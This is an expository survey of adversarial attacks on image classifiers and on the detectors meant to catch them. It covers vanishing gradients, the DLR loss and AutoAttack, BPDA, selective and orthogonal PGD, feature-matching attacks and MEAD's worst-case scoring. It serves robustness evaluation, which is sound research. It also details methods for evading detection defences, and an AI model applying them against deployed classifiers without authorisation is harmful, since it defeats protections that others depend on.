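
| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Cross-entropy gradient for each logit | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | −0.295, 0.259, 0.035 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 30, 20, 0 | −0.000045, 0.000045, about 10⁻¹³ | 10 | −0.33 |
| 600, 400, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 200 | −0.33 |

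Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so the three classifiers are equally easy to fool. A defender could produce the last one by multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 200, and PGD on cross-entropy would then fail completely.

Rounding distorts the gradient even earlier. Once the true class's logit leads by about 18, single precision stores p_y as exactly 1, so the first term of the gradient becomes zero and the attack raises the wrong classes' logits without lowering the true one.

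Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw this in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD barely lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

Small gradients can also weaken an attack well before they round to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a detector whose designers had left the sign operation out of PGD. Without it, the step size depends on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy can be 10⁻⁵ or less on a confident classifier. At a budget of 0.1, the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues found the mistake because such a large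 gap between the two losses is unusual.

### The DLR loss and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(Z_y − max Zᵢ) / (Z_π₁ − Z_π₃), where the maximum runs over the wrong classes

Here Z_π₁ and Z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack maximises this loss, which is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. If every logit Z becomes aZ + b, with a > 0, the constant b cancels in both differences and the factor a cancels in the ratio. Rescaling and shifting the logits in this way therefore doesn't change the loss for any image, or its gradient with respect to the pixels.

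This is useful in an attack on a detector, because the weight λ balances the classification term against the detector's score. Multiplying the logits by 200 also multiplies the margin loss by 200, so λ would have to grow by the same factor to keep the balance, but with DLR it would not have to change. However, DLR continues to rise after the label changes, from 0.2 for the narrowly misclassified cat photograph to 1 for the confidently misclassified one. An attack that maximizes DLR can therefore go well past the decision boundary, as it does with cross-entropy.

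Croce and Hein compared the losses using Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. At set points, it checks whether fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the highest loss so far has stalled. If either is true, it halves the step and resumes from the image with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack, rounded down to a whole percentage. The budget was about 8/255 for every classifier, and each row is named after the researchers who trained the classifier.

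| Classifier | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78% | 40% | 44% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Pang and colleagues | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Cross-entropy was slightly the best loss against the first classifier, which was trained on attacked images, but it made the last one, which was completely vulnerable, look robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that the last classifier's largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant to counter vanishing gradients lowered accuracy just from 24% to 18%, so vanishing gradients explained only part of the failure. This defence gives each class a fixed point and labels an image by the nearest one. Minimising the squared distance to a wrong class's point brought accuracy below 0.5%.

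Across 43 classifiers with L∞ budgets, average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual classifiers, the margin loss was at most 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. With L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, an attack that minimises the perturbation, and one that searches randomly without gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published classifiers without adjusting any settings. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower.

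None of AutoAttack's four attacks includes a detector's score, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to detection defences. A high detection rate against it is therefore evidence only about attacks that ignore the detector. AutoAttack is not always enough even for ordinary classifiers, since it only partly defeated two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

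AutoAttack is still a common test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier that scored 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, call it the de facto standard, but argue that the margin loss and DLR discard useful information by ignoring most of the logits. They return to cross-entropy and rescale the logits first:

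CE( T · Z / Δ ), where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With T = 1, the logits 600, 400 and 0 become 3, 2 and 0, which restores the full gradient. An earlier version of the loss used T = 1 for every image. Yu and colleagues instead choose the T that minimises a bound on the numerical error, and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. With only two classes, the best T before the attack succeeds is about 1.28, which lowers their bound by only about 3% compared with T = 1.

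### Obfuscated gradients

A defence's design can also hide the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no useful derivative, random choices may change the gradient each time, and a long chain of computations may make the gradient vanish or explode. They found the problem in seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and broke six completely and one partly.

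They list several signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- a single-step attack works better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradient works better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

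A tester can check for most of these with little effort. But the list is incomplete, so a defence that shows none of them may still have misleading gradients.

Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around a missing derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. BPDA runs the real defence to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The attack then keeps raising the pixel until it passes 105 and the rounded value jumps to 110.

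In general, if a defence applies g and then the classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

Replacing g with the identity works for an attack on the classifier, but it fails for an attack on the reconstruction error ‖x − r(x)‖. The approximation implies that r(x) changes exactly as x does, so x − r(x) stays constant and the computed gradient is zero. A tester needs a different approximation, such as holding r(x) fixed during each step, which moves the image towards its current reconstruction. Attacks on ordinary autoencoders do not need an approximation because exact gradients are available.

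Tramèr and colleagues later warned that BPDA works on a function without a derivative only when a good differentiable approximation exists. One of their cases was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its original test used BPDA without averaging over the random deletions, and left accuracy at 35% on CIFAR-10. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step lowered accuracy to 15%. They also found that ME-Net's reconstructions were not close to the input images, although the original test had assumed they were.

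### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN rebuild each input with a generative model and classify the result instead of flagging images. Like reconstruction-based detectors, they rely on the assumption that attacks push images away from natural ones.

PixelDefend uses a model that estimates how probable an image is. It searches near the input for the most probable image and gives that to the classifier. The paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It dismissed attacks on the whole system because computing a gradient through the search would take a lot of computation and the gradient would vanish. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient with BPDA, and accuracy fell to 9%. They still had to run the real search when computing the output, because the attack was completely ineffective when they replaced the search there too.

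Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short vector z into an image of a handwritten digit. For each input x, the defense searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖, then classifies G(z). Its designers attacked it by computing a gradient through every step of this search. Even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, which is one of the warning signs above.

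Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples. They searched for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. This always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. The attack never has to compute a gradient through Defense-GAN's search, because it builds the image directly from z.

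A detector that measured the distance from an image to the nearest output of G would give these adversarial examples a reconstruction error of zero, lower than that of almost any real photograph or scan. A better reconstruction model would not help, since the images lie exactly on the surface that the model has learned.

However, these images did not defeat Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so it often returned a somewhat different image that the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the real system and lowered accuracy to 55%, with L2 distances of up to about 4. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they did not fully break, apparently because of its imperfect search.

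### When the detector's gradient is misleading

Athalye and colleagues also studied a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours grow inside the network. The detector's designers had added its score to the attack loss and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate.

The score has a gradient, but it reflects only the image's current nearest neighbours, not the ones that replace them as the attack changes the image. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks using this loss either failed to fool the classifier or failed to evade the detector.

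They then attacked the classifier alone, aiming for high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images, almost the same as the 98% it passed of clean images. This detector was trained on adversarial examples and did not reconstruct its inputs, but the result matches the one for the capsule detector on SVHN, where an attack that ignored the detector also beat a detector-aware one.

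### How a weighted sum undoes its own progress

Even if both gradients are accurate, combining them can cause an attack to fail. Suppose an image has only two pixels. Moving in the direction (1, 0) lowers the classification term, which brings the image closer to a wrong label. Moving in the direction (−3, 1) lowers the detector's score. With λ = 1, the attack adds them:

(1, 0) + (−3, 1) = (−2, 1)

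This step lowers the detector's score, but it also moves the first pixel by −2, which is the wrong direction for the classification term. If the image was already misclassified, the step may restore the correct label.

A smaller λ gives the step (1 − 3λ, λ). It helps with classification only if 1 − 3λ is positive, so λ must be below 1/3. It helps against the detector only if its dot product with (−3, 1), which is 10λ − 3, is positive, so λ must be above 0.3. Only values between 0.3 and 1/3 make progress on both goals. The gradients change as the image moves, so a value that works at one step may fail at the next.

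Bryniarski and colleagues call the result perturbation waste. The attack uses up its perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold, while the classifier still gives the right label. The attack can also produce an image that the classifier confidently mislabels but the detector easily catches.

### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two alternatives that do not need λ. One of them, selective PGD, works on one goal at a time. It follows only the classification gradient until the classifier gives the target label, then only the detector's gradient, and it switches back if the label is lost. The reconstructive attack described earlier also keeps the two gradients separate, but it takes a step for each goal in every iteration.

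In the two-pixel example, a detector step of (−3, 1) cancels three classification steps of (1, 0), so the attack takes four steps to move the image by (0, 1).

Orthogonal PGD makes the same move in one step. It removes the part of the detector direction that affects classification:

(−3, 1) − (−3)(1, 0) = (0, 1)

Moving this way still lowers the detector's score, and for a small enough step it leaves the classification term almost unchanged. When the attack is working on the classifier, it does the reverse and removes the part of (1, 0) that affects the detector, which leaves (0.1, 0.3). With L for the classification loss and s for the detector's score, the attack moves against

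∇L − (∇L · ∇s / ‖∇s‖²) ∇s, while the label is not the target

∇s − (∇s · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L, once it is

Read in standard notation, the paper's formula reverses the projections, although the text explains the intended version. In the example, it would give (4, 0) and (−3.9, 1.3). These are the selective directions with different lengths, so a tester who copied the formula would not be running orthogonal PGD. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats the notation.

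Taking the sign of each step, as PGD normally does under an L∞ budget, can also make the step no longer orthogonal to the detector's gradient. The sign of (0.1, 0.3) is (1, 1), and its dot product with (−3, 1) is −2, so this step would raise the detector's score. Orthogonal PGD also makes little progress if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because removing the conflicting part leaves almost nothing.

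### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal PGD on four detectors and selective PGD on the first three, with full knowledge of each:

- Honeypot plants patterns in the classifier during training that attacks tend to find, and flags images that trigger them;
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's hidden layers;
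- the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with another that sees a transformed version of the image;
- SPAM looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

SPAM's tests used ImageNet, and the other detectors' tests used CIFAR-10. Bryniarski and colleagues did not run selective PGD on SPAM because it processes only about one image per second. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that produced the chosen label and passed the detector, at FPRs of 5% and 50%.

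| Detector and L∞ budget | Orthogonal, 5% FPR | Selective, 5% FPR | Orthogonal, 50% FPR | Selective, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, 0.01 | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 50.5% |
| Honeypot, 8/255 | 100% | 99.6% | 92% | 62.8% |
| DLA, 0.01 | 37.4% | 83% | 16.3% | 44.1% |
| DLA, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 71.8% | 86.5% |
| SID, 0.01 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% | 49.1% |
| SID, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 88.6% |
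| SPAM, 0.01 | 98.8% | – | 54% | – |
| SPAM, 8/255 | 100% | – | 62% | – |

(The paper's text gives Honeypot's success rate as above 99.9% even at 50% FPR, which contradicts the 93% and 92% in its own table.)

At a budget of 0.01, the attacks in the original papers had succeeded at most 13% of the time on any of these detectors. Weak attacks can be very misleading. For example, FGSM on Honeypot lowered the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector's AUC was 0.994.

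Neither attack was always better. Selective PGD succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal PGD on DLA at the smaller budget, while orthogonal PGD did much better on Honeypot and SID at 50% FPR. A tester should run both and count an image as undetected if either one succeeds.

The success rates at 50% FPR are high partly because both attacks keep lowering the detector's score after the image evades detection. This uses some of the budget on a goal already met, but makes the result less sensitive to the threshold.

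These detectors do not reconstruct images, so their failure is only indirect evidence about reconstruction-based detectors. The SPAM result is also weaker than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network.

Orthogonal PGD has since become a common test for detectors, including ContraNet and newer ones. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes it as a way to bypass detectors and proposes training the detector on attacks against itself. Bryniarski and colleagues discouraged applying the method blindly, because a different defence may need a different attack.

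### Matching a clean image

Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences, almost all of which had already faced detector-aware or similarly tailored attacks, and broke every one. For several detectors, they made the classifier's internal representation of the attacked image resemble that of a clean image from another class, instead of minimising the detector's score.

One detector adds random noise to the input and flags it if the predicted class's lead over any other class shrinks too much. It catches ordinary PGD attacks on cross-entropy because they tend to produce an abnormally large lead, which noise reduces sharply, and ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks because they stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. To evade the detector, an attack needs a lead similar to that of a clean image, which neither loss is designed to produce.

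Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% its designers had reported. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none.

The same idea worked on a classifier that reconstructs its input. For each class, the classifier encodes and decodes the image, then combines the reconstruction error with three other terms to produce a logit. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

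Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms, a cross-entropy on the decoded label, varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone lowered accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Adding the detector's score to the loss was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, the system first passes the image through part of an existing network, Φ, so they instead minimised ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖², the squared distance between the features of the attacked image x′ and those of a clean image x_t. This succeeded every time, because if the features match, everything the system computes from them must match too.

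That reasoning applies to a detector that reconstructs a classifier's hidden layers, because an attack that matches a clean image at an early layer also matches it at every later layer, and so does any reconstruction error computed from those layers. It does not apply to a detector that measures reconstruction error in pixels, because two images can have the same features and very different pixels. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching is also harder when the classifier was trained on attacked images.

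### Losses that reward the wrong result

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

One defence has a separate detector for each class, and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high enough score. Its designers tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then maximised the highest score from any wrong class's detector. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, this attack can improve its loss by raising the ship detector's score, even though only the dog detector decides whether the image passes.

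Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t and increased its lead over the other classes in the classifier to a small safety margin. They then maximised only detector t's score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, the system's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defence, which takes its label from the detectors, a similar change to the attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

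These drops are among the smallest in the study. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower the figures much further, because the defence was simple and doubling the number of steps or adding restarts changed the result by only about 1 point.

Adding terms to an attack's loss can make it harder to optimise. The detector whose designers left the sign function out of PGD flags an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. Its designers combined four terms in one loss with a single weight.

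Tramèr and colleagues used none of those detector terms. They ran ordinary PGD to get a confident adversarial example x′, and then looked for an image on the straight line between it and the original:

α x′ + (1 − α) x

The attack moved the image towards the original if it resisted noise but was too far from the decision boundary, and moved it back if it was too close. This search lowered accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

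## 2022 to 2024: Scoring a detector against several attack losses at once

While Tramèr, Bryniarski and their colleagues were building attacks around particular detectors, designers of new detectors often still tested them on a few standard attacks. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) trains a detector to reconstruct explanations of clean images, which are maps of how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision. The detector flags an image if it reconstructs the explanation badly. The AEAE detector in *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses one small autoencoder to look for both large perturbations, through high reconstruction error, and small ones, through a change in the classifier's output after reconstruction.

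Tests like these can't show how a detector would perform if the same attacks used a different loss. *MEAD*, a 2022 evaluation framework, attacks every image with several losses and scores the detector on the worst case.

### Three more attack losses

Besides cross-entropy, *MEAD* uses three losses that researchers had previously applied to training classifiers or spotting their mistakes, but not to testing detectors. If pᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i on the clean image and qᵢ is its probability on the attacked image, the attack maximises one of these:

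KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Fisher–Rao = 2 arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ) )

Gini = 1 − √( Σᵢ qᵢ² )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the classifier's output on the attacked image is from its output on the clean image. Neither uses the true label. KL has no upper limit, while Fisher–Rao cannot exceed π. The Gini loss depends only on the output for the attacked image and measures how uncertain the classifier is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. This loss includes a square root that the usual Gini impurity lacks, but the two versions rank images identically and their gradients point the same way.

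The cat photograph from earlier shows how the losses differ.

| Image | Probabilities (cat, dog, ship) | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Narrowly misclassified | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Confidently misclassified | 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 5.01 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy, KL and Fisher–Rao are highest for the confidently misclassified version. The Gini loss is highest for the narrowly misclassified version, and lower for the confidently misclassified one than for the clean photograph. An attack that maximises the Gini loss therefore tends to end near the decision boundary, and may fail to change the label, because the class probabilities can be nearly even while cat's is still slightly the highest.

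The derivative of KL with respect to the attacked image's logit Zᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero for every class when the attacked image is identical to the clean one. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point, but FGSM and BIM start from the clean image, where KL gives them no direction to move in. Fisher–Rao has a sharp minimum at the clean image, like the absolute value of x at x = 0, so its gradient is undefined there.

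The published success rates suggest that this did not stop the attacks. With KL at an L∞ budget of 0.03125 (about 8/255), PGD, FGSM and BIM together fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier an average of 1.86 times per image. PGD can account for at most 1 of those, so FGSM and BIM together account for at least 0.86. Rounding errors or a small random start may have moved FGSM and BIM off the clean image, but *MEAD* does not mention the problem. It would be safer to repeat the test with an explicit random start.

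### A test with two clouds of points

*MEAD* illustrates the effect of the loss with a small artificial dataset of 300 points from each of two normal distributions in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier with one hidden layer learns to separate the two classes. PGD then attacks it with cross-entropy at an L∞ budget of 1.2 and with Gini at a budget of 5. Each attack lowers the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Cross-entropy moves points into the other class's region, while Gini moves them to where the classifier is least certain.

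The next step is to train a support vector machine as the detector, using clean points and attacks generated with one of the losses. The table gives its accuracy on clean and attacked points together.

| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy | Tested on Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

A detector trained on attacks that use one loss is much less accurate on attacks that use the other, and training on both is a compromise. This is a reasonable demonstration for supervised detectors, but it is less relevant to reconstruction-based ones, which do not learn from attacks and so cannot overfit to a particular loss. The attack budgets also differ by a factor of four. The centres of the clouds are only 2 apart in L∞, so a budget of 5 lets the Gini attack move a point almost anywhere in the data. The experiment therefore shows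 that the two attacks produce different images, but the difference may not come from the loss alone.

### Worst-case scoring

To score a detector, *MEAD* groups attacks by norm and budget. For each clean image, it keeps only the attacked versions in the group that fooled the classifier. The image counts as a true positive if the detector flags all of these versions and as a false negative if it misses at least one. False positives are clean images that the detector flags, as usual.

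This is the same as giving each image the lowest score among its successful attacks:

s_min(x) = min s(x′), over the attacked versions x′ of x that fool the classifier

The detector catches all of them at threshold τ exactly when s_min(x) > τ. The worst-case AUC is therefore the chance that a random attacked image's s_min is higher than a random clean image's score.

Suppose four losses each fool the classifier on every image, and the detector catches 90% of the attacks from each loss. The worst-case detection rate depends on which images it misses:

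- 90%, if it misses the same tenth of the images for every loss;
- 60%, if it misses a different tenth for each loss;
- 65.6%, or 0.9⁴, if the misses are independent.

The worst case therefore contains information that the four separate detection rates lack, because it shows how much the misses overlap.

The formula printed in *MEAD* does not match this description. It defines a true positive as an image for which every attack both fools the classifier and triggers the detector. If the cross-entropy attack fails on an image and the detector catches the other three, the formula counts it as neither a true positive nor a false negative, although it is explicitly a true positive in the text. The difference can be large. Suppose all four attacks succeed on 50 images and only one succeeds on another 50, and the detector misses at least one successful attack on 10 images in each set. The detection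 rate is 80 out of 100 under the text's definition but 40 out of 60, or 67%, under the formula, which excludes the 40 images in the second set with no misses. A correct formula would require at least one attack to succeed and the detector to flag every attack that does.

Worst-case scoring also lowers the AUC expected from random scores. If a detector assigns scores at random and four attacks succeed on an image, the clean image has the lowest of the five scores one time in five, so the worst-case AUC is 0.2 instead of 0.5. With twelve successful attacks it is 1/13, or about 0.08. If the score depends only on the original image and not on the attack, the AUC stays at 0.5. *MEAD* describes one of the supervised detectors, KD-BU, as worse than random in most settings on CIFAR-10, but this is true only by the usual standard of 0.5. KD-BU's worst-case AUC under L∞ averaged 0.368, while random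 scores would have given roughly 0.1 because eight to ten attacks per image fooled the classifier.

An attacker who does not know the detector cannot tell which of the four attacked images will get past it. If the detector misses each image independently 10% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while worst-case scoring gives a success rate of 34%. To reach 34% in practice, the attacker would have to submit all four images and would usually set off several alarms. Worst-case scoring is good for finding weaknesses, but it is a realistic estimate of risk only if the attacker can keep trying with little consequence.

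### Results for MagNet and feature squeezing

*MEAD* tests two unsupervised detectors, MagNet and feature squeezing, and three supervised ones. Feature squeezing simplifies an image by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and treats a large change in the classifier's output as a sign of an attack.

The attacks include PGD at seven L1 budgets from 5 to 40, PGD at seven L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2, and PGD, FGSM and BIM at six L∞ budgets from 0.03125 to 0.5. Some groups also contain attacks that do not use the four losses, such as DeepFool and Square Attack, which is a random search that needs no gradients. The table gives the AUC of the two unsupervised detectors, averaged over each norm's groups.

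| Detector and norm | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, CIFAR-10, L1 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.509 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.792 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.780 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, L1 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.737 | 0.749 |
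| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.730 | 0.775 | 0.757 | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| MagNet, MNIST, L1 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| MagNet, MNIST, L2 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| MagNet, MNIST, L∞ | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST, L1 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.798 |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST, L2 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
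| Feature squeezing, MNIST, L∞ | 0.808 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.790 | 0.764 |

On average, the attack's loss function makes almost no difference to how well MagNet detects adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this is largely because MagNet barely works against any of the L1 and L2 attacks. Its average AUC of about 0.8 against L∞ attacks comes mostly from attacks with very large budgets. With cross-entropy, its AUC is 0.60 at a budget of 0.03125 and 0.98 at 0.25, where every colour value can change by up to a quarter of its range.

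MagNet scores very well on MNIST, but some of its results rest on few images. At an L∞ budget of 0.03125, its AUC is 1.00 for every loss. On average, only 0.14 of the 12 attacks in that group succeeded per image, so at most 14% of the images contributed. Some of those may be digits the classifier got wrong before the attack, since the scoring formulas do not exclude them.

Feature squeezing is far more sensitive to the attack loss on CIFAR-10. At an L1 budget of 40, its AUC falls from 0.990 with the cross-entropy loss to 0.714 with the Gini loss, and its FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 68.1%. The next table shows how the gap changes as the L2 budget grows, along with the share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier.

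| L2 budget | Success, cross-entropy | Success, Gini | Feature squeezing, cross-entropy | Feature squeezing, Gini | MagNet, cross-entropy | MagNet, Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 39% | 24% | 0.746 | 0.689 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 45% | 0.873 | 0.747 | 0.473 | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 64% | 0.962 | 0.757 | 0.507 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 94% | 70% | 0.990 | 0.712 | 0.537 | 0.544 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 70% | 0.993 | 0.711 | 0.593 | 0.545 |
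| 2 | 94% | 70% | 0.993 | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.545 |

Feature squeezing flags an image when squeezing it changes the classifier's output by a large amount. If an attack makes the classifier 99% sure that a cat is a dog, and squeezing the image restores a confident "cat", nearly all the probability moves from dog to cat. An attack on the Gini loss leaves the classifier undecided, perhaps with 45% for dog and 40% for cat. Even if squeezing raises cat to 70%, the change is much smaller, and squeezing an ambiguous clean photograph could produce a similar change. *MEAD* gives a related explanation, that unsupervised detectors easily mistake images near the decision boundary for natural ones.

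Reconstruction error does not depend on the classifier's output, so the attack's loss can affect it only by changing the size or pattern of the perturbation. This probably explains why MagNet's AUCs for cross-entropy and Gini are so close up to an L2 budget of 1 and then separate, reaching 0.672 for cross-entropy and 0.545 for Gini at a budget of 2. Cross-entropy rewards the attack for using the whole budget, while the Gini loss has a maximum that the attack can reach with a smaller perturbation. Under the Gini loss, both detectors' results and the attack's success rate barely change between budgets of 1 and 2, which suggests that the attack produced much the same images at both. *MEAD* does not report the sizes of the perturbations, so this explanation is an inference. MagNet's divergence detectors do use the classifier's output, but the results look like those of a detector that relies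 mainly on reconstruction error.

MagNet's AUCs are probably below 0.5 at small budgets because the images easiest to attack have low reconstruction errors. If so, the AUC should move towards 0.5 as the attack succeeds on more images. The cross-entropy results follow this pattern, with the AUC rising from 0.426 to 0.507 as the attack's success rate rises from 39% to 93%.

Attacks that use the Gini loss are sometimes easier to detect than attacks that use other losses. For feature squeezing on MNIST at an L1 budget of 40, the AUC is 0.908 for Gini and 0.825 for cross-entropy, the reverse of the ranking on CIFAR-10. A perturbation that large may survive squeezing, in which case a confident wrong prediction stays that way. Gini is also the easiest loss to detect for a supervised detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), whose AUC on CIFAR-10 at the same budget is 0.933 for Gini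 and between 0.838 and 0.850 for the other losses.

Worst-case scoring also reveals a weakness in that LID detector that scoring each loss separately misses. The detector's worst-case AUC is 0.549, which is 0.289 below its lowest single-loss result, so its low scores must often fall on different images for different losses. Under the same conditions, MagNet's worst-case AUC is 0.527, equal to its lowest single-loss result, so if it misses an image attacked with one loss, it generally misses that image with the others too.

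### Problems with the comparison

On CIFAR-10 at an L1 budget of 40, attacks using cross-entropy fooled the classifier on 95% of images, Gini on 70%, KL on 62% and Fisher–Rao on 54%, so the single-loss AUCs describe different sets of images. Doubling the budget from 20 to 40 raised KL's success only from 61% to 62% and Fisher–Rao's only from 52% to 54%. Athalye and colleagues list such a plateau as a sign that an attack is failing for technical reasons, and it is especially suspicious on a classifier with no defence. More random starts or rescaled logits might strengthen both attacks, but the effect on detection is hard to predict.

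Unequal success rates also explain why a detector sometimes scores better in the worst case than against a single loss. At the same L1 budget, feature squeezing has an AUC of 0.714 against Gini alone and 0.746 in the worst case. If Gini fools the classifier on 70 of 100 images and the detector misses 30 of those attacks, the detection rate for Gini is 40/70, or 57%. If other losses fool the classifier on 26 more images and the detector catches all of those attacks, the worst-case detection rate is 66/96, or 69%. The detector still misses the same 30 images, but they are a smaller share of the total. *MEAD* gives the same explanation.

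The undetected rate avoids this problem. In the example, 30 of the 100 images get through both under Gini alone and in the worst case. Adding a loss cannot lower the worst-case undetected rate, because an image that gets through with one loss still counts when the tester adds others. *MEAD* reports only AUC and FPR95, so readers cannot calculate undetected rates from it.

The groups also differ in size. Most L1 and L2 groups contain four attacks, PGD with each of four losses. The L∞ groups on CIFAR-10 contain 12 or 13 because they combine each loss with PGD, FGSM and BIM. If a detector catches each attack 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it catches all four attacks on 65.6% of images but all twelve on 28.2%. *MEAD* finds L∞ attacks the hardest to detect and attributes this to the number of attacks in those groups. A fair comparison of norms would need the same number of attacks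 for each.

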